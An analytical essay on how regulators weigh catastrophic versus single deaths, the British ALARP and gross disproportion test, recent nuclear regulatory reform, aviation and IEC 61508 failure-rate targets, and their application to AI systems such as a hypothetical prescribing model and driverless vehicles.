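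The researchers asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty per cent agreed that they are and 67 per cent disagreed. Those who disagreed may have thought the two equally bad, so a second question is more informative. It asked whether London Underground should spend a fixed sum on preventing 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years in large accidents or in small ones. Forty-six per cent preferred to prevent the small accidents, 23 per cent the large ones, and 31 per cent thought the two options equally good.

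To measure how strong these preferences were, the researchers varied the number of small accidents prevented until each person found the options equal. On average, a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times a death in a small one. The researchers later decided that averaging the ratios was misleading. If half of a group values A at twice B, and the other half values B at twice A, the average ratio of A to B is 1.25, but so is the average ratio of B to A. They instead gave each person's preferred option a score of 1 and the other option a fraction, then compared the average scores. This lowered the figure for large accidents from 0.98 to 0.79.

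Some participants doubted that spending money on preventing large accidents would prevent them, because the causes of such accidents are unique and unpredictable. That is a judgement about whether the spending would work, so these results don't show that people think disasters matter less.

In a 1998 survey of 130 people, 20 per cent thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. Shortly afterwards, a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people. Researchers then questioned 150 people in the London commuter area, at least 40 per cent of them regular rail users, and 23 per cent held the same view. The disaster was recent and heavily reported, but it seems to have made little difference to this opinion.

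*Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010), the largest of the British studies, found a small premium. Its two surveys covered 1,033 people at home and 1,957 online, according to Jones-Lee and Spackman. Compared with preventing the death of one responsible adult passenger in a train accident, preventing a death in a large collision caused by a signal failure was valued 1.18 times as highly, and preventing one in a large tunnel fire 1.11 times. The victim's responsibility mattered far more. Preventing the death of an adult trespasser taking a short cut was valued at 0.41 times the baseline, and that of a drunken passenger who fell from a platform at 0.33 times.

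British Rail had assumed a much larger premium. From 1994 it valued preventing a death at £2 million, 2.8 times the figure for roads, where a risk affected many people who had little control over it. It based the multiplier on the judgement of experienced decision makers. The rail industry dropped the distinction in 2003, after the surveys of the public failed to support it.

Studies outside transport mostly agree with the British ones. Rheinberger and Treich tabulated 19 results on choices about human lives and classified 13 as pointing towards accepting catastrophes, three as mixed and three as pointing towards aversion to them. Slovic and his colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of single-death accidents or of accidents that kill 300 people. More than 70 per cent chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although the other choice would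 have cut expected deaths by 10 per cent. In Sweden, Carlsson and colleagues found in 2012 that the public preferred to prevent frequent single deaths, while administrators were evenly split.

In one of the three exceptions, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) asked people to compare the certain loss of one life in a group with an independent risk for everyone. In a group of 100, each person would face a risk of 1 in 100, which leaves a 26 per cent chance of two or more deaths. Rheinberger and Treich report that 100 of the 118 participants preferred the certain loss. But nobody knew who the victim would be, so participants could choose the certain loss without condemning a particular person, as in the third row of the table above. When Keller and Sarin repeated the experiment, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risk. The other two findings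 of aversion came from a survey about nuclear power and from 22 senior French officials, some of whom had safety duties.

All these answers are hypothetical, and the wording can reverse them. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. When the descriptions mentioned lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain result. When they mentioned deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble. In a later version by Druckman that mentioned both, 43 per cent chose the certain result.

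People may also be poor at imagining large numbers. The difference between 1,000 and 1,100 deaths feels smaller than the difference between none and 100, an effect psychologists call psychophysical numbing. A regulator who took a low exponent straight from the surveys might be repeating this error. Although the surveys are good evidence against the claim that the public demands extra weight for disasters, they give little support to the view that disasters deserve less.

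### Dread of a type of death

British Rail's multiplier combined the size of an accident with dread, lack of control and blame. These are separate factors, because people can dread a cause of death that kills one person at a time. HSE commissioned research to separate dread from ordinary concern about likely risks, and *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reported the results.

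In one of the studies, researchers questioned 78 people in small groups in four British cities. Participants first learned how likely the average person was to die each year from various causes. They then had to accept a small increase in one of two risks, such as an extra 10 in 50 million, knowing the existing size of each risk but not its cause. After choosing, they said how large that increase would have to be for them to switch to the other risk. The researchers later repeated the questions with the causes named. Any difference between the two sets of answers was due to the type of death.

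People dreaded murder, drowning, train accidents and fires in public places. Murder and drowning usually kill one person at a time, so dread doesn't require a disaster. Pedestrian accidents caused little or no dread, and results were mixed for hazardous plants, the sites for which regulators had set their limits.

Dread had little effect on how much protection people wanted, because most of the deaths they dreaded were also unlikely. Someone may fear a train crash more than a car crash and still want cars made safer first, because a car crash is more likely to kill him. Chilton and colleagues recommended valuing the prevention of a death at £1.38 million, in 2004 prices, in every context they studied.

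A second study asked people to choose as citizens setting priorities for society. The victims' age, who was to blame, and long suffering before death mattered most to them. Michael Spackman, who reviewed the literature in the same report, argued that the scale of an accident may also matter more to people as citizens than as passengers concerned for their own safety. For a passenger, dying is no worse because 99 others die too, but the same person may care as a citizen whether the country can trust its railways. This limits what we can learn from surveys of passengers.

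### HSE's move to expected deaths

In its now-withdrawn guidance, HSE preferred expected deaths to its weighted index, the "risk integral", because recent research had "questioned the use of explicit mathematic scale aversion". HSE did not name the research, but the rail and dread-risk studies fit the description.

The guidance also leaves out the exponent in the risk integral, but we can infer it from HSE's upper boundary of about 500,000 and lower boundary of 2,000. Applying N^1.4 to the accidents on HSE's two lines gives about 520,000 and 1,900, so the exponent was probably close to 1.4. The surveys imply much lower values. If the large accidents in the Underground study killed about 27 people each, a ratio of 0.79 corresponds to an exponent of 0.93. If the large rail accident in the study by Covey and colleagues killed ten, a premium of 18 per cent corresponds to 1.07. Rheinberger estimated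 0.84 in a study of road accidents.

| Basis for the exponent | a | Single deaths equivalent to one accident that kills 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rheinberger's road study | 0.84 | 48 |
| Underground study, revised method | 0.93 | 72 |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 100 |
| Covey and colleagues, large collision | 1.07 | 138 |
| HSE's risk integral | about 1.4 | about 630 |
| Slope of the Dutch line | 2 | 10,000 |

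The last column extrapolates from the surveys to accident sizes they didn't cover, so it is only a rough guide. Even so, none of the survey results is close to the Dutch exponent. Ranking sites by expected deaths is easier to defend than either of the two weighted methods.

Under HSE's guidance, inspectors could still consider public outcry and loss of confidence after a disaster when they judged whether the cost of a safety measure was out of proportion to its benefit. This is better than building those concerns into an exponent, because an inspector has to state which concern applies to the site.

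### Failures of software

The argument from destroyed communities rarely applies to software. A faulty update to a prescribing system could kill 100 patients across a country without any village losing a third of its people. The argument could apply if driverless cars all failed in one city on the same evening, which could also overwhelm ambulances and hospitals. In that case the analyst should estimate the additional deaths and add them to N. The same goes for patients harmed because thousands of clinics have to switch off their prescribing system at once for repairs.

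Loss of trust does apply, and it can lead to more deaths. If a crash scares passengers into switching from driverless cars to cars that crash more often, the additional deaths are a consequence of the first crash. But the number of people killed in that crash is a poor predictor of how many passengers will switch, because one death that the company tried to conceal could damage trust more than ten that it investigated openly.

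The argument that accidents are signals applies most strongly to software. A worn bolt on one car may not be a problem on others, but when software misreads a pedestrian's reflective jacket, every car that runs the same version has the fault and will probably repeat the mistake in the same conditions. If investigators estimate that the fault will kill 20 more people a year unless the company corrects it, the regulator should count those expected deaths, although only one person has died so far. The formula N^a gives that first death a weight of 1 whatever the value of a, so a regulator who relied on it would respond too weakly to the warning.

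People may also dread being killed by a machine more than being killed by a tired driver or a careless doctor. The dread-risk studies did not measure this. If the dread exists and deserves weight, it is a reason to place a higher value on preventing each death caused by a machine, even if the software only ever harms one patient.

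## How much must be spent to reduce a risk further

A limit on risk gives an operator no reason to reduce the risk below that limit. In Britain, a separate duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) provides that reason, and it applies even to broadly acceptable risks. But the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's independent regulator of nuclear sites, tells its inspectors in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025) that a company can meet this duty in full and still run an unacceptable risk.

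### The disproportion factor

The Court of Appeal set the test for how much precaution is enough in Edwards v National Coal Board (1949). The side of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and the Coal Board argued that shoring up its roadways would cost too much. The court held that an employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The employer may refuse a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

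The courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and HSE has no formula for it. When analysts express the test in numbers, they let an operator refuse a measure only if

cost of the measure / (deaths prevented × value of preventing a fatality) > disproportion factor

The value of preventing a fatality is the sum that cost-benefit analysis uses for reducing expected deaths by one, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one expected death, which is close to the British Treasury's figure. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* mentions a railway project that spent over £300,000 per bat on a tunnel to protect a colony, and puts the amount per bat at a sixth of the Treasury's value for a human life.

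The usual disproportion factors go back to the Sizewell B inquiry, where John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested some rules of thumb. According to the Review, nuclear companies and regulators have since settled on a simpler scale, with a factor of 10 at the upper limit of tolerable risk and 1 at the lower limit.

| Who runs the risk | Disproportion factor | Most an operator must spend to prevent one death, at £2 million per fatality |
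|---|---|---|
| Workers (Sizewell B) | Up to 3 | £6 million |
| Public, low risk (Sizewell B) | About 2 | £4 million |
| Public, high risk (Sizewell B) | About 10 | £20 million |
| Anyone at the upper limit (nuclear practice) | 10 | £20 million |
| Anyone at the lower limit (nuclear practice) | 1 | £2 million |

A factor of 1 is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Higher factors favour the people who face the most risk, but the £20 million spent to prevent one death among them could prevent ten deaths elsewhere at £2 million each. This objection is strong when a health service spends from a fixed budget, but weaker when a company pays, because the money it saves on precautions will probably go to its owners rather than to someone else's safety.

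### A prescribing system

Imagine an AI system that writes three million prescriptions a year for one million patients. (All the figures in this example are invented.) It makes a mistake in 1 prescription in 3,000, which is 1,000 mistakes a year, and one mistake in 1,000 kills the patient, so the system causes one expected death a year. For £1 per prescription, or £3 million a year, pharmacists could check everything before it goes out, and they would catch half the mistakes. At £2 million per fatality prevented,

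ratio = £3 million / (0.5 × £2 million) = 3

If the disproportion factor is 10, the operator must pay for the check, which cuts the error rate from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 6,000. If the factor is 2, the operator may decline the check. The factor also determines whether the system may act autonomously, because the check requires a person to approve every prescription.

The factor depends on who is at risk. If all patients are equally at risk, one death a year gives each a risk of 1 in a million. This is at the lower limit, so the factor is 1 or 2 and the operator may refuse to pay for the check. If all the deaths occur among 10,000 patients with a rare condition, each of these patients has a risk of 1 in 10,000. This is the upper limit for the public, so the factor is 10. But pharmacists then need to check only those patients' prescriptions. If these make up 1 per cent of all prescriptions, the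 check costs £30,000 a year and the ratio is 0.03, so the operator has to pay for it whichever factor applies.

ONR expects companies to consider partial measures like this one, and the reason is clear from what happens when they don't. Suppose the risk is spread across all the patients, but the system can tell which prescriptions are most likely to be wrong:

| Prescriptions checked | Yearly cost | Deaths prevented a year | Ratio |
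|---|---|---|---|
| All | £3 million | 0.5 | 3 |
| The riskiest tenth | £0.3 million | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| The other nine-tenths | £2.7 million | 0.1 | 13.5 |

An operator that considers only the full check can refuse it at a factor of 2, and so avoid a partial check that is worth its cost whichever factor is used. A regulator that considers only the full check would require all of it at a factor of 10, including £2.7 million of checking that even that factor does not justify.

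### Why the tolerated error rate falls

Under ALARP, a regulator tolerates the error rate that remains after the operator has adopted every required safeguard. This rate falls when safeguards get cheaper. If a second AI system could check prescriptions as well as the pharmacists do for 10p each, the yearly cost would be £300,000 and the ratio 0.3. The operator would then have to adopt the check whatever the factor, and an error rate of 1 in 3,000 would no longer be tolerated, even though the prescribing system had not got worse.

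The tolerated rate also falls as more people use the same software. Having pharmacists check prescriptions costs more as the number of prescriptions grows, but correcting the model costs about the same for one clinic as for a thousand. Suppose that better training would halve the mistakes for £5 million a year. With one million patients, the ratio is 5. With ten million patients, the system would cause ten deaths a year, the training would prevent five of them, and the ratio would be 0.5. ONR ignores whether a company can afford a safety measure and holds large and small companies to the same standard. Under that standard, an AI start-up could not argue that it lacks the money for a measure, but it could argue that the measure would protect too few patients to justify the cost.

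Rising incomes also lower the ratio, but more slowly. HSE increases the value of preventing a fatality in line with national income per head, which it assumed was growing by about 2 per cent a year. If the check's cost stayed at £3 million, its ratio would fall from 3 to 2 in about 21 years. Pharmacists' pay would probably rise too, so income growth matters more for safeguards that need little labour.

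An operator therefore has to keep checking whether its error rate is still low enough. Nuclear operators already do this. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects them to compare old plants with modern standards, though it may excuse them from upgrading a plant that will close soon if the closing date is irrevocably fixed.

Software developers could easily abuse that exception. A one-off safeguard that costs £4 million and prevents half a death a year has a ratio of 0.4 over ten years, ignoring discounting, but a ratio of 4 over one year. A developer that replaced its model every year could refuse almost any one-off safeguard by saying the current model was about to be replaced. If the safeguard would also work on the next model, the regulator should count the years the service will run.

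### Tightening without end

ALARP's demands appear to slow down as risk falls, despite the objection that they never stop. Halving the prescribing system's mistakes prevents half a death a year, and halving them again prevents a quarter, so each further halving is worth half as much as the last. At a factor of 2, the operator would have to pay up to £2 million a year for the first halving, £1 million for the second and £500,000 for the third. The operator would have to keep adding safeguards only if they kept getting cheaper, and in that case it is reasonable to require them.

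In practice, standards can also rise for reasons unrelated to cost. Operators seldom calculate a ratio. They adopt "relevant good practice", the controls that normally satisfy the duty in similar circumstances, and HSE does not let them use cost-benefit analysis to undermine it. Each new plant then becomes the example for the next. The Review's taskforce found that this process raised expectations with no clear link to any increase in risk. The nuclear regulator lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had declined, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

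The taskforce gave the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a proven design whose makers sought British approval, as an example of the problem. Some ONR inspectors objected to how it lifted spent fuel, citing a 30-centimetre lifting limit from Sizewell B, a fundamentally different reactor. One alternative would have needed a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense.

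The makers also added costly air filters, which reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, then under the industry's standard risk model the filters lowered a person's risk of fatal cancer by 1 in 200 million for each year of exposure. Even if 100,000 people benefited fully, the filters would prevent one death every 2,000 years, which is worth £1,000 a year at £2 million per death. At a factor of 10, ALARP would have required the makers to spend at most £10,000 a year.

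The gross disproportion test would probably have let the makers refuse the filters, so the example is a better argument for doing the calculation than against using the test. The Review reports that most ALARP assessments in the industry rely on qualitative arguments, and that companies often add equipment because they expect arguing with the regulator to take more effort. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue, over earthquake protection at a new facility, it saved about £94 million and nine months.

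AI regulators could start the same ratchet. If one developer pays pharmacists to check every prescription, a regulator may come to expect every developer to do so, even for the low-risk prescriptions where the ratio is 13.5. Developers who foresee this have a reason not to try new safeguards. A regulator can avoid the problem by asking what a safeguard costs and what harm it prevents before treating it as good practice.

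### Safeguards that are hard to price

The calculation may also need numbers that nobody has. Pharmacists who see thousands of correct prescriptions may stop paying attention and catch far fewer mistakes than expected. If the check prevents 0.1 deaths a year instead of 0.5, its ratio is 15, and the operator is allowed to refuse it even if the factor is set at 10. If it prevents 0.7, the ratio is about 2.

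Both HSE and ONR ask for a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with different assumptions to see whether the answer changes. When it does, as here, an AI operator can often get better numbers cheaply, and more easily than anyone can test a reactor's containment building. For example, it could insert 200 known mistakes among the prescriptions awaiting a check, count how many the pharmacists catch, and remove any they miss before they reach a patient.

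Costs can be exaggerated too. ONR allows a power station to count the profit it loses while installing a safety measure, but not the cost of a shutdown that would have happened anyway. By the same reasoning, a developer that is about to retrain its model may count only the extra cost of the safety training. ONR also expects companies to consider new risks that a measure creates. If waiting for a pharmacist delayed urgent drugs and caused 0.1 deaths a year, the check would save a net 0.4 lives a year, and its ratio of cost to benefit would rise from 3 to 3.75.

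### Benefits lost to delay

Suppose the prescribing system, even with its mistakes, prevents five deaths a year. Holding it back for six months to add the check would lead to 2.5 more deaths. The check saves half a life a year, so it would take five years to make up for the delay. If something better replaces the system after two years, the delay will have led to more deaths than the check prevented.

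The current British test leaves out those 2.5 lives. ONR lets a company count only its own costs, and believes it has no legal power to consider national needs such as cutting carbon emissions or "keeping the lights on". This is a gap in ALARP as a model for AI, because a delay often harms patients rather than the operator.

Counting the lives would not always favour an early launch, however. An operator could put a quick safeguard in place first and a fuller one later, as ONR already recommends for nuclear sites. The estimate of five lives a year also needs as much evidence as the estimate of deaths weighed against it. A company eager to launch has a strong incentive to overestimate the lives.

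### The British dispute

The gross disproportion test has been in dispute since 2011, when the Supreme Court decided Baker v Quantum Clothing, a case about factory workers whose hearing was damaged by noise. Lord Mance called the test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires an employer only to do what is reasonably practicable. The Review notes that lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding. ONR's guidance still follows Edwards.

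The Review appeared in November 2025. Its authors, a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton, blamed excessive caution for much of the cost of British nuclear power and made three proposals that bear on ALARP:

- The government, and not the regulators, should define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector. It should also direct regulators to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there are strong and compelling reasons not to.
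- Regulators should review all their numerical targets to match that definition and international standards.
- New legislation should replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. The test would consider the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could harm and how badly, the cost and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

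Nail (2025), writing for the law firm Burges Salmon in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, said that the last proposal closely follows one from the firm and would affect industries well beyond nuclear power. It would also fill the gap over lost benefits, since a regulator could consider what patients lose from a delay. But it contains no number, so the pharmacists' check, with a ratio of 3, might pass or fail depending on how an inspector weighed the six considerations.

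The proposed direction on low risks would suit AI badly. An annual risk of 1 in a million per person causes one expected death a decade among 100,000 people living near a power station, but 60 expected deaths a year among 60 million users of an AI system. The present duty would clearly require the system's operator to spend £1 million on a safeguard that would prevent half of those 60 deaths. Under the proposed direction, the operator could refuse unless the regulator found a compelling reason to object.

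The taskforce's main example of an excessive target is ONR's objective for the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site. The objective is 0.02 millisieverts a year, which is HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million divided by the standard estimate of cancer risk, 5 per cent per sievert. A transatlantic flight gives a passenger four times as much, and the average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources. These comparisons show that the target is low, but whether meeting it costs too much depends on the plant. By the same estimate, the average person's dose carries a yearly risk of about 1 in 7,400, which is higher than HSE's limit for the public, yet nobody thinks that this allows a power station to impose as much again.

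The government replied on 13 March 2026. It accepted every recommendation in principle but would not carry out all of them exactly as proposed (Minhinick, 2026, *Building our nuclear nation*). Its plans for ALARP differ greatly from the taskforce's. The taskforce had wanted to abolish the "grossly disproportionate" test, but ministers promised to define the term in law and described the change as one for employers in the nuclear industry (UK government, 2026, *Building our nuclear nation*). An independent expert panel would clarify how the sector should apply the terms "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable", but would not revise the tolerability framework, the legal dose limits or the model of radiation risk. Ministers also promised to let ONR consider climate, economic growth and national security. The energy minister told Parliament that the changes to the proportionality rules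 would not reduce protection for workers or the public (Shanks, 2026, *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*).

The expert panel was due to report by June 2026 and does not appear to have done so by early December. (ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026) describes a different panel, under Lord Vallance, which oversees the reforms as a whole.) The government also promised to consult on the legal definition by the summer and make final changes by the end of the year. The consultation does not seem to have opened, so the changes look unlikely to be made on time. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a joint plan to make regulation more proportionate was still to come in August.

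Regulators have moved faster. In September ONR published a policy stating that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept, not a legal requirement. It also consulted from July to September on a full revision of its safety principles, with the final version due in December (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). ONR was supposed to follow the panel's advice in that revision, so it may have to finish the document without the advice or amend it later. In November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported that the government still aimed to complete the whole programme by the end of 2027.

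Some critics reject the programme's premises. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government has downplayed safety risks and never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. That comparison matters for any test that counts lost benefits, because society loses much less from a delay to one power station, or one prescribing system, if something else can do the job in the meantime.

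### The American rule

The United States has a similar duty for radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires its licensees to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), which means as far below the legal limits as is practical, given the technology and the cost of improving it. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to reconsider ALARA. Congress has been working on other parts of nuclear regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) reports that a House committee approved six bills in September 2026 on fuel-cycle licensing, hearings, technical review, staffing and transparency.

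The executive order challenges the science behind ALARA, which assumes that every dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size. If doses below some threshold are harmless, money spent on reducing them further is wasted. The British government kept the assumption of proportional harm and questioned only how cautiously the industry applies it. Whichever country is right about radiation, the American argument has little force against an ALARP duty for AI, because a wrong prescription is just as harmful when such errors are rare. Halving the number of the same mistakes would halve the number of patients they kill.

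## Turning a limit for society into a failure rate for a machine

A regulator may limit how many deaths a year a fleet of driverless cars can cause, but the engineer who designs the brakes needs to know how often the brakes may fail. To work that out, somebody has to divide the limit among everything that could cause a death. Aircraft regulators did this decades ago, and their result, a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour, now serves as a precedent for people who want a fixed error rate for AI.

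### Aviation's one in a billion

British regulators began the calculation when they certified Concorde in the 1960s, according to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator's guidance for makers of large aircraft. JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from Europe's aviation authorities, gives the reasoning in three steps:

- Accident records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours.
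- Faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours, and new designs should do no worse.
- Nobody could tell whether a design met that target without analysing all its systems together. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely, and gave each an equal share.

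1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of faults produces it. The figure is therefore a limit for one kind of disaster, not for each component or for the whole aircraft.

The first two numbers are rough estimates from experience, but JAA admits that the regulators chose the third "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each occurring as often as the limit allows, its systems would cause a serious accident every 3.3 million hours, three times the intended rate. The regulators also started from the accident rate at the time, so they took the risk passengers already tolerated as the standard, much as HSE did with roofers and miners.

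Less severe failures may happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

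Within the top category, the scheme sets the same limit for a failure that kills two people as for one that kills 300, so it gives less weight to large disasters than even the British FN line does.

Engineers then divide the limit again within each failure condition. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if a backup has already failed unnoticed and the main system then fails. In an FAA example, if the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of order, the main system may fail once in a million hours, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 is one in a billion per hour. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so the FAA expects manufacturers to look for any fire, design error or maintenance mistake that could cause both.

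The FAA treats the resulting figures as aids to judgement. It says they are not its goals for the accident rate, and that meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. With narrow exceptions, it also forbids designs in which any single failure would cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A regulator who applied this rule to AI would check what safeguards catch a model's mistake before considering how rare the mistake is.

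### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, starts from the accident that would happen without protection. An engineer estimates how often that accident would occur, compares the estimate with the tolerable frequency, and makes a safety function, such as an automatic shut-off valve, responsible for the difference:

highest failure probability = tolerable frequency / frequency without protection

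The chemical site has ten faults that could each kill 50 people. To keep the whole site within HSE's limit of one such accident in 5,000 years, the engineer could allow each fault one accident in 50,000 years. If one of the faults, an overfilled tank, would cause an explosion every ten years without protection, the shut-off valve has to make explosions 5,000 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in every 5,000 times the plant needs it.

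The standard sorts these requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Failures per occasion when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
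| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The shut-off valve needs SIL 3. If the operator also builds a blast wall that protects everyone in nine explosions out of ten, the valve may fail 1 time in 500, and SIL 2 is enough. If even SIL 4 is not enough, the engineer has to redesign the plant or add a different kind of safeguard.

An AI developer could easily use the wrong column. The first is for functions that a plant needs about once a year or less. For software that checks a million prescriptions a day, SIL 4 allows 10 to 100 failures a day under the first column, but at most one dangerous failure in about 11,400 years under the second.

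In 1992 the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would not accept a claim that software had a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand, which is the boundary between safety integrity levels (SIL) 3 and 4.

### Why software gets no failure rate

Hydraulic pumps wear out, so their maker can run thousands of them and count the failures per hour. Software instead fails when an input exposes a mistake that was in the specification, design or code from the start. The JAA wrote that "it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after development and testing, and that its probability methods therefore do not directly apply to software.

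The FAA relies instead on development assurance, which controls how engineers write and check the software. The more severe the possible effect on the aircraft, the more rigorous the process must be. Under DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, the levels run from E, for software that cannot affect safety, to A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision, and at level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. No level corresponds to a failure probability, so meeting level A does not show that software fails less than once in a billion hours.

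IEC 61508 makes a similar distinction. A safety function needs a calculated failure probability for its hardware, but it also needs protection against design mistakes, which comes mostly from the development process.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority fix an acceptable failure probability for an AI model and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical test would then show whether the model complies. They cite aviation's DO-178 standard and one-in-a-billion figure as proof that such thresholds are possible for highly complex systems. Aviation regulators' guidance doesn't support that use of the figure. It sets a numerical limit for the loss of a function, but when the function depends on complex software, regulators ask for a rigorous process.

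A numerical failure rate may still be justified. Engineers can run a neural network on millions of sampled inputs and count its mistakes, which gives them better statistics than they have for many rare mechanical failures. But this argument depends on the quality of the sample, and aviation's experience does little to support it.

The test that Levy and Perl recommend also measures something narrower than an error rate, because it starts only from inputs that the network classifies correctly. It makes small random changes to these inputs and estimates how often the changes lead to a mistake. If a network never recognises a child in a wheelchair, pictures of such children don't enter the score.

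Development assurance doesn't transfer easily either. DO-178 calls for engineers to trace software back to its requirements, but training sets the millions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody can say which requirement a given number serves. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, has a working group on certifying such networks.

Even a perfect process would not make software safe if its specification were wrong. Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft crash on record has been blamed on a failure of software certified under DO-178. Yet 346 people died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down, as its faulty specification required, in response to a false reading from a single sensor.

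### The European and United Nations rules for driverless vehicles

Among existing rules for AI, the closest equivalent to aviation's figure is in a footnote to Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022. Under the regulation, manufacturers must set their own criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. The footnote gives an "indicative" criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on current accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, which "could be considered" when fully automated vehicles enter the market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

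The European figure of one death per 10 million hours covers the entire automated driving system. Aviation's figure of one in a billion hours is 100 times lower, but it covers only one failure condition out of an assumed 100, so the total for all aircraft systems is also one in 10 million hours. The two totals still aren't equivalent, because the aviation total counts serious accidents, each of which may kill hundreds of people, rather than deaths.

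Measuring by the hour also favours slow vehicles. At one death per 10 million hours, a lorry that averages 100 kilometres an hour would cause one death per billion kilometres, and a town shuttle that averages 20 would cause five. Like a limit for each chemical site, an hourly limit doesn't cap total deaths. It allows about one death every 22 months if 1,500 vehicles each run for ten hours a day, and 365 deaths a year if a million do.

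JRC, the Commission's research centre, says in its guidance that the figure comes from aggregate data on European road accidents and does not reflect how competent and careful drivers perform. Under the regulation, manufacturers should consider such drivers where data exist, so the footnote is probably too lenient by the regulation's own standard. JRC adds that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice.

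A stricter provision than the footnote requires manufacturers to show that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each scenario that matters for safety. A car that is more dangerous than human drivers near schools therefore fails the requirement, even if it is much safer than they are on motorways.

The footnote is still in force after the latest amendment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removed the cap of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for cars that park themselves and added technical requirements for them. The cap remains for other fully automated vehicles.

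The United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The version for countries that approve vehicles before sale is not yet in force. On 30 July, the UN notified governments that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

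Under the central principle of the global rules, an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). The principle does not specify how much risk is unreasonable. ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts" but does not explain what these are, as Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues point out in *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies*. They want manufacturers to state the remaining risks openly, justify them and plan how to keep reducing them, which is close to the British ALARP duty.

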